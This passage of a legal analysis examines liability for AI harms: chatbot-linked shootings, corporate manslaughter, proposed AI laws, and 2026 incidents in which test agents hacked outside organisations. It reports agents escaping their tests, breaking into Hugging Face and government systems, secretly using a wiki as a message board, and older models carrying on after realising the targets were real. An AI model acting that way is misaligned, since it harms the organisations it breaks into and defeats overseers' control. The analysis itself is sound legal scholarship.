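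Federal prosecutors seem reluctant to bring such cases. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was discussing digital assets but added that the law is the same for every technology. His policy does not bind state prosecutors.

Courts have not settled whether a supplier who knows about a crime but doesn't care is an accomplice. *Rosemond* left the question open for a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal. English law is stricter. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a judge said that a man who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he is interested only in the money. On that view, a company that learned of a user's specific plan and kept answering the user's questions would be at real risk of criminal liability. But OpenAI closed the Tumbler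 Ridge shooter's first account, and failing to call the police does not ordinarily count as aiding a crime.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

American federal law makes it fairly easy to convict a company once an employee is guilty. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal shipping rebates, the Supreme Court held that a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. For serious crimes, however, many states require that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct.

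Either way, prosecutors need a crime to impute to the company. No one at OpenAI is thought to have read the Florida gunman's chats before the shooting, so no employee can have intended to help him. Just Security suggests that courts might one day treat an AI agent as the employee, asking whether it acted within its "employment" and for the company's benefit. It mentions *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a civil negligence case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about fares. But under *New York Central*, courts impute a complete crime to the company, including the mental element, which an AI system cannot supply.

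Pooling employees' knowledge is one way to try to convict a company when no single employee is guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Suppose that one reviewer at an AI company knows a user is angry with his old school, and another knows he has bought a rifle. Pooling might let a jury find that the company knew both facts. It would not show that the company wanted a shooting, and later courts have mostly refused to find guilty intent by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees. Messages that no employee had read would probably not count either, because the doctrine adds up what employees know.

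### Manslaughter

A prosecutor can instead charge the company with its own homicide offense, arguing that it was criminally careless in releasing or running the system. In most of the United States, such a charge requires recklessness, meaning the defendant knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. Florida's manslaughter statute uses the phrase "culpable negligence", but the state's courts require something close to a reckless disregard for human life.

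Indiana prosecuted Ford after three people died in a burning Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the flaw and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. The California case of *People v. Knoller* (2007) suggests how much evidence of prior warnings a prosecutor may want. Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened or attacked people and other dogs, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. Just Security concludes that a developer would be at risk only after similarly specific and credible warnings, and rates the present risk as low. But companies are sometimes convicted. In 2020, the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment.

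In English law, a defendant can be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter without being reckless. The defendant need not have noticed the danger, provided that a reasonable person would have seen a serious and obvious risk of death and the failure was exceptionally bad. But in *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who missed a fatal condition because she had not examined a boy's eyes properly. It held that the risk must be obvious from what the defendant actually knew, not from what a proper examination would have revealed. By the same reasoning, a manager who never looked at a user's messages would probably escape conviction, however careless it was not to look.

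Companies were even harder to convict under the old English rule, because the prosecutor had to prove that a senior individual was guilty and that this person's guilt counted as the company's. The case against P&O over the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, in which 193 people died in 1987, collapsed for that reason. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the requirement. An organisation is now guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of its duty of care to the victim, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect of it, and the prosecutor need not prove what anyone knew.

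If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had happened in Britain, management's alleged decision to overrule the safety team would be the kind of evidence the Act was written for. The prosecutor would still have to persuade the judge that OpenAI owed strangers a duty of care, which is the unsettled question in the civil suits. The prosecutor would also have to persuade the jury that OpenAI's failure caused the deaths, even though someone else killed the victims deliberately.

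### The innocent-agent doctrine

Criminal law has long held people responsible for killing through someone blameless. In an English case of 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a shelf, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the dose herself, because the child was an innocent agent.

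The doctrine fits a user who gives an AI agent a lethal task, such as shutting down a hospital's ventilators. The user intends the killing and the agent carries it out. Strictly speaking, though, a court hardly needs the doctrine, because an AI system is not a person and the user has used a complex weapon. The chatbot cases so far are simpler still, because the user did the killing himself.

The doctrine of innocent agency rarely applies to a developer. The person behind an innocent agent must have the mental element of the crime, and a company that releases a general-purpose model does not intend anyone's death. The agent must also be blameless, which a user who plans a massacre is not. A prosecutor might describe a killer as innocent if he was legally insane, as someone deep in a delusion could be, but someone at the company would still need to have used him to kill. A developer who secretly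 trained a model to sabotage hospitals would meet that condition.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Attorney General Uthmeier announced his criminal investigation on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's chat logs. The legal theory is aiding and abetting, which in Florida covers anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026).

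The state's subpoena demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence, self-harm and cooperation with the police, from March 2024 to April 2026. It also asked for organisation charts, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. These would help to show who was responsible for safety, but may not show what those people knew. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says in The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) that a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. The published list of demands does not mention internal emails or the results of safety tests.

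OpenAI denies responsibility on the same grounds as in the civil suits and says it shared information with the police on its own initiative, according to WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026). In late April, Uthmeier added the killing of two University of South Florida students to his investigation. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours would hear a gunshot. The timing of each answer matters, because advice on hiding a body cannot have aided a murder if ChatGPT gave it after the killing.

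The investigation was still open in September, and no charges appear to have followed by early December. On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a new law that would make companies criminally liable when an AI system they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime. The proposal suggests that he may not be confident in the existing law. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that his office did not say what a company would have to know or intend. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the penalties would include fines, payments to victims, outside monitoring and suspension of business in the state, and that legislators are unlikely to take up the proposal before March.

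### Would a person have faced murder charges?

When he opened the investigation, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Florida juries may convict an accomplice only if he consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something meant to help. Whether a person in ChatGPT's place would meet that test depends on what one assumes the person intended.

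A gun-shop assistant who explained a shotgun's safety catch would not be guilty of a crime if he had heard nothing else from the customer. A friend who had read months of messages about despair and school shootings, and then explained on the day of the attack what happens to campus gunmen, would probably be under arrest. Jurors could infer from his answers that he understood the plan and wanted it to succeed. But if they believed his claim that he had thought it was idle talk, he would not be guilty of murder as an accomplice.

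The remark is plausible for the friend only because a person who gives such answers usually knows what he is doing. Replacing the chatbot with a person therefore adds the mental element that is missing from the case against OpenAI. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in a note for the law firm Jones Walker, identify this element as the central problem.

Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* discusses an easier standard to meet, "reckless indifference to human life", which can be enough to convict some accomplices of murder in California. The article notes that this standard applies only to felony murder, a killing in the course of another serious crime such as robbery. It therefore doesn't cover a planned shooting that isn't part of another such crime. Even if the standard applied, prosecutors would have to show that a human was recklessly indifferent.

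### The GUARD Act

A bill in Congress would avoid these difficulties by creating a new offence. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, deals mainly with children's access to AI companions, but it would also add federal crimes. One is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide, injure themselves, carry out imminent violence or kill. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offence. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted violence, or that any child acted on what the chatbot said.

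The version that the U.S. Congress published in October 2025 was broader. It covered designing and developing a chatbot as well as releasing it, and one offence applied if the chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objected that this was vague and punished design choices, not harm. The later text answers part of that objection, but a general-purpose model used by millions of teenagers will still occasionally say almost anything. A company that tests carefully and finds one dangerous reply in a million would arguably know that its chatbot solicits violence, so the offence, like a duty to report known threats, could reward companies that do not test. Prosecutors could argue that a company that never tested was reckless, but they would have to show that it was aware of the risk.

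The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). It does not appear to have become law by early December. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before the November election. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It would not have covered the Florida shooting, because the accused was an adult and in the alleged chats the chatbot mostly answered questions he asked.

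### Prosecution and hindsight

The best argument for prosecuting companies is that a company can treat damages as a cost of doing business. A conviction also publicly condemns the conduct, and Tokson expects it would seriously harm a company's reputation even if the sentence were modest. Fines might not deter much. PG&E's was about $3.5 million, and Florida's civil complaint values OpenAI at roughly $850 billion, as Rinkerman (2026) notes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. Court-ordered monitoring could matter more, because it would change how the company operates.

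The objection is that a jury would look only at the one conversation that ended in a massacre, out of millions of similar ones that led to no violence. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24 per cent of participants thought a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. Among others who had the same evidence about the risk but were also told that the flood had happened, 57 per cent judged the city negligent for not having paid.

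That finding is a strong reason not to convict companies of negligence, but a weaker one where the law requires recklessness. Recklessness depends on what people knew at the time, which documents written before the death can prove. For example, an email could show, without relying on hindsight, that a safety team described a particular danger and a manager rejected a workable remedy. The published allegations about Tumbler Ridge are closer to this example than anything yet public about the Florida shooting. The objection about hindsight applies most strongly to Uthmeier's proposed law, unless its final text includes a mental element.

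Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that regulation would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecutions. Regulation and prosecution can also work together. Rinkerman describes the case of Gree, whose American subsidiary sold dehumidifiers that caught fire. Two executives received sentences of 38 and 40 months in 2025, after a jury found that they had kept the hazard from the federal consumer-safety agency. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the executives wanted a fire or caused a particular one, because a statute required them to report dangerous defects immediately. No comparable federal law required OpenAI to report the account it closed in June 2025.

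## AI agents that break into computers without being told to

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. The reported losses are data, money and time, not lives. In the chatbot cases, a human decided to kill, and that decision is the biggest obstacle for the families suing over ChatGPT. No human criminal was involved in the agents' break-ins, so people suing over them would not face that obstacle, but prosecutors would have no obvious person who intended to break in.

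### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented intrusion hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to break into another company's servers. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Its agents had also compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal.

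OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs may have been reckless, while missing them would have been careless at most. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. In September the company promised a framework for reporting such escapes (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026).

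On 29 September the public learned of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had also entered Australian government systems. The agents took data from government websites there. By November the company had told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had warned dozens of organisations that agents had entered their systems. California alleges that some of these agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

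Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its agents had hacked three organisations. OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic did not name the organisations, none of which had noticed. It had eased its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and an outside company, Irregular, ran the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The older models carried on after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest one stopped.

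Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing for a similar intrusion into another company, and that Google has made a comparable disclosure. Little else is public about either incident.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. For most of its offences, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant accessed a protected computer without authorisation and had the required mental state.

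Access is the easiest of these to establish. The prosecutor would argue that the company accessed Hugging Face's systems by running software that did so. In practice, a "protected computer" is almost any machine connected to the internet. The definition covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications, so the Australian systems probably qualify.

Whether access was authorised depends on what the agent entered. Hugging Face had not let OpenAI into its internal systems. But in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court thought that collecting data from web pages open to everyone was probably not access without authorisation. If the German wiki let anyone edit it, agents that only left messages there may not have broken the Act. On 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity, an AI company, broke the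 Act when its agents entered Amazon accounts on behalf of customers who had consented. No court has yet decided how to establish intent when an AI system intrudes on its own initiative, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

The mental element is the main difficulty. It varies between offences, and the Act treats the access separately from the harm that follows.

| Offence | Mental element for the access or transmission | Mental element for the harm |
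|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intent | None |
| Reckless damage | Intent | Recklessness |
| Causing damage and loss | Intent | None |
| Sending harmful code or commands | Knowledge | Intent to cause damage |

A prosecutor therefore has to prove only recklessness about the damage, but must prove that the break-in was intentional. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The Act's recklessness offence does not fit reckless testing well, because the prosecutor would still have to show that the company intended the access.

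The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage, because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI wanted its models to hack inside a test, so the kind of intent that Morris had is missing unless someone at the company meant the models to leave the test.

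### Why a former official would not charge

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said of these intrusions, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The department's charging rules support his view, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of its conduct, the facts that made the access unauthorised. A company that believed its agents were confined to a test environment did not know that they were in someone else's computer.

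A company that finds out an agent is inside a stranger's network and leaves it running can no longer say that it was unaware. The key evidence is then the internal records of who saw which alert, and when. The non-profit that sued OpenAI in September alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control before the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If that allegation is true, Bailey's objection is much weaker.

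Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". This is a better argument than the Florida attorney general's remark about charging ChatGPT with murder, because an employer could well be guilty too if an employee hacked a competitor to finish an assignment. But it has the same flaw, because replacing the AI with a person adds the mental element that the crime requires and the actual case lacks.

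The result also depends on what the intruder knew. Suppose Anthropic had hired a human tester, told her that everything she could reach was a simulation, and connected her to the internet by mistake. She would have a good defence until she realised that the targets were real. If she noticed and carried on, as the older Claude models did, she would be in serious legal trouble. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm himself accepts that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, and that he asked Congress for strict liability instead.

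Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, gave a different answer from Bailey's. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents escaped in this way could claim not to have known what they might do. He thinks that after the second, third or fourth escape, another would be "knowing".

Anthropic's figures show three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, so whoever started a given run had good reason to expect no incident. But if Anthropic repeated all the runs at the same risk, the chance of at least one more incident would be about 95 per cent. Whether the company "knows" that an intrusion will happen therefore depends on whether a court looks at the single run or the whole programme. Criminal courts usually look at the particular act. A builder who puts up enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die, but the law does not treat that as killing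 someone knowingly. Knowing that something might happen is normally the basis for recklessness, which is not enough for the access element of the offence.

A prosecutor could also argue wilful blindness, which American courts treat as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. Switching off the monitoring after several escapes might meet this test, but merely having poor monitoring would not.

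Companies may be easier to convict under other countries' laws. Australia's federal hacking offences also require intent and knowledge, but its Criminal Code lets a prosecutor establish both against a company by proving that its corporate culture tolerated or led to the offence. California's complaint blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. Evidence of that culture could help prove intent and knowledge in an Australian prosecution, while in an American one it would only be background.

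American officials have shown little interest in bringing a test case. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first noticed the intrusion, according to Above the Law, but the FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has promised only to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". No charges appear to have been filed by early December.

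### Suing under the Act

The Act also lets victims sue for compensation and court orders. They usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring systems. Hugging Face's response included a review of more than 17,000 actions by the agents, so its losses would probably meet that threshold. The company has two years to sue, until about July 2028.

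The standard of proof is lower in civil cases, but the claimant must still prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) treat a company's legal exposure for autonomous intrusions as an open question in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert for the law firm Ballard Spahr.

A second obstacle to suing under the Act is a sentence Congress added in 2001 that bars claims for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Two years earlier, Toshiba had agreed to a settlement worth about $2.1 billion in a suit over faulty floppy-disk controllers that relied on the Act. A claim that OpenAI trained its model badly, or built an insecure test environment, is arguably a claim about negligent software design. The victim would do better to challenge the decision to run dangerous agents without watching them, which is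 conduct rather than design. The exclusion applies only to claims under the Act, so it does not bar ordinary negligence claims.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

Negligence suits the facts much better, because the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. The usual rule against liability for a stranger's crime gives the company little help, since the company itself was running the agents. Testing a model's hacking skills with safeguards off is risky enough that a jury could expect careful isolation and constant monitoring. In Anthropic's case, the jury might have to divide the fault between Anthropic and Irregular. A victim's own weak security could reduce its award, and its customers might sue it as well.

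The difficulty is that American courts generally do not let people recover purely financial loss in negligence, meaning loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost their customers. California's supreme court rejected the businesses' claims for lost income in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once they were allowed.

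Suppose an agent disables a hosting company for a day. The hosting company spends $2 million on repairs, and 1,000 online shops that depend on it lose $10,000 each. The shops' losses total $10 million, five times the hosting company's, but under the usual rule they could not recover any of it in negligence. They might have a contract claim against the hosting company if its terms of service allow one. The hosting company has a stronger negligence claim, particularly if the agent destroyed or altered its files, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

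People whose records an agent has seen also face a limit on claiming damages in federal court. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm is not enough on its own, so an employee whose date of birth leaked may have to wait until somebody misuses it. None of these limits would affect the family in the hospital example, because negligence law fully recognises death as a harm.

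### Trespass and tigers

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and courts have applied it to computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel staff. California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor slowed them down. The claim might therefore not cover agents that only copied files, but it would cover agents that overloaded a server. The interference must also be intentional. Someone who takes another person's coat by mistake has no defence, because they still meant to take that coat. A company has a stronger defence if it did not mean its agents to touch any outside computer.

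Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers' position to owning a tiger. He told Tucker that an owner who puts no lock on the cage is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it. He stopped short of calling the models tigers without locks. His version of the comparison describes negligence, because the owner's fault is the missing lock. The law on tigers is stricter, since someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes however good the lock was.

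American courts apply similar strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual modern test, the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Testing powerful hacking agents is uncommon, but the known intrusions have caused no reported physical harm, and better isolation would probably have prevented them. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to shipping a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

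Victims therefore face an awkward choice between claiming strict liability and claiming negligence. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, calls the July attack the first by an autonomous agent. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that some security researchers blame human error in setting up the test. An escape that no one could have prevented would support strict liability, while a badly configured test would support negligence, which is the stronger claim on the public evidence.

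The law on dogs may fit AI agents better than the law on tigers. In many American states, an owner is strictly liable for a bite only after learning that the dog is dangerous. Kajunju's point about repetition is weak in a hacking prosecution but would make good sense under such a rule. No court has yet extended the rule to software.

### Claims and investigations after the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face had not sued by late July and does not appear to have sued since. Delangue asked OpenAI to publish the complete records of its agents' actions and to commit $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither at the time. The records would be useful to many people outside Hugging Face, because they could show how visible the escape was while it was happening.

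The first known lawsuit came from an outsider, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. The suit asks the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST relies on California's hacking statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone or something else to access it. That wording fits a company and its agent better than the federal Act's does. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

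LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can contest that without blaming the agents' autonomy.

LASST may also be the wrong plaintiff. Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and the computers belonged to Hugging Face. Section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff". A group can sometimes sue under California's Unfair Competition Law if it has lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted as such a loss the staff time that a doctors' association had diverted to fight an insurer's policy. LASST would need to show something similar. The court does not appear to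 have ruled on LASST's suit by early December.

The state does not have that problem. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and breaches of the Unfair Competition Law. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces.

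A public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right that the public shares. The state can bring the claim without proving that the hacking was intentional or that the state itself lost money. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. But lead paint was in homes across the state, and OpenAI will probably argue that a series of separate intrusions harmed particular organisations and not the public. Bonta responds that anything connected to the internet could be broken into next.

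In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure conditions under constant watch. MLex (2026) reported doubts about whether consumer-protection law covers internal tests of products that are not on sale. A claim about false assurances largely avoids those doubts, because OpenAI made the assurances publicly. Any penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Counting eighty escapes at $2,500 each would give a penalty of $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But in a case about pelvic implants, Californian courts counted each misleading communication separately, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million.

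Other states have so far used letters and subpoenas. On 4 August a coalition including the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to check that its test environment was really isolated. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the coalition asked for records about testing, monitoring and employees' concerns, and told OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced attacks. Alabama then issued a subpoena, announced on 24 August in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California also issued subpoenas before it sued, and says OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

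At the federal level, Ohm and others have suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the intrusions as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. There is some precedent in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which an appeals court let the commission pursue a hotel group whose weak security had exposed guests' data to hackers. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It has to obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In early October, people were still discussing what the commission might do.

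*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled. Such warnings protect a company from investors who later complain that it hid a risk, but they also make it harder for the company to tell a victim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

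On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover AI agents. Hawley had already said his plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. The bill is separate from the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill about being able to shut models down.

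*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the bill's terms. According to the report, operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

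"Should have known" is a negligence standard, not the recklessness standard Hawley describes, and it could send people to prison for a danger they had not noticed. It would also do little to narrow the offence, because every leading developer knows that its models can hack. The main issue in almost every case would be whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a jury would decide that after an intrusion had shown that they failed. The operator's offence is also oddly framed. An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would need to know whose recklessness counts.

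If the final text follows 葉's account, it would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI knew its models could hack and left safeguards off on purpose. Anthropic could argue that it took a reasonable precaution by arranging for a test without internet access, and that its contractor misunderstood. Congress would also have to deal with the conflict between a right to sue developers over missing safeguards and the Act's existing ban on claims for negligent software design.

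Bailey doubts that such an amendment would help, because laws like the Act are supposed to be technology-neutral. One practical reason for this principle is that technical definitions become outdated. The Act's definition of a computer, for example, still excludes automated typewriters and hand-held calculators. A special rule for AI agents would also lead to disputes about what counts as an agent. If a simple self-copying program and an AI agent both shut down the same hospital, it is hard to see why only the agent's developer should be guilty of a crime.

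But the Act requires intentional access because its drafters assumed that a person would pick the target. When software picks the target, the same neutral wording lets the company that released it avoid liability for a break-in that would send a human hacker to prison. Congress could close that gap without mentioning AI, by making it an offence to run software while consciously disregarding a serious risk that it will enter other people's computers. This would cover Morris's program as well as OpenAI's agents. It would also worry security researchers, whose scanning tools sometimes reach computers they weren't meant to. The Justice Department decided, partly through Bailey's own work, not to prosecute such researchers for research done in good faith. An exception for them would have to be narrow, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also testing security when their agents escaped.

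## When a state answers for an attack run by AI

Hacking statutes apply to people and companies. When an AI agent breaks into computers abroad, the injured country may also have a claim against another state under international law. The rules on such claims are in the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by Chen, Coco and other Chinese and European lawyers, explains that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, treats their rules on attribution as binding custom.

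### The steps of a claim

Suppose a military cyber unit releases an AI agent to map the network of a foreign port, and the agent shuts down the port's cranes for a week. The injured state must first point to an act or a failure to act, in this case the unit's release of the agent. That conduct must also be attributable to the other state, and it is, because the unit belongs to that state's armed forces.

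The conduct must also breach an obligation, most likely the duty to respect sovereignty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) applies the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial guide by experts. Under that test, a state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes the other's territorial integrity, or interferes with or usurps its inherently governmental functions. Stopping the cranes would probably infringe territorial integrity. Britain, however, denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

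The state that released the agent may then offer an excuse. The main ones are consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. If the agent malfunctioned, the obvious excuse is force majeure, which covers an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply with its obligations. But a state loses this excuse if it helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk, and a state that releases an unpredictable agent into a foreign network appears to do both.

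If the state has no legal excuse, it must stop the agent and make full reparation. It must restore the port's systems as far as possible and pay for the remaining financial loss, including proven lost profits. It may also have to apologise. The sum can be lower if the port was careless about its own security. Collecting it may be difficult, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

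None of these steps requires intent unless the particular obligation does, as the ban on genocide does. The mental element that obstructs hacking prosecutions is therefore a smaller problem here. EJIL: Talk! gives the harder example of a defensive model that attacks another state without its operators' knowledge. Their ignorance would matter if the duty to respect sovereignty required intent. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) favours judging such operations by effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. That seems the better view, since a state could otherwise avoid responsibility by using tools it does not understand.

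### Armed forces and intelligence agencies

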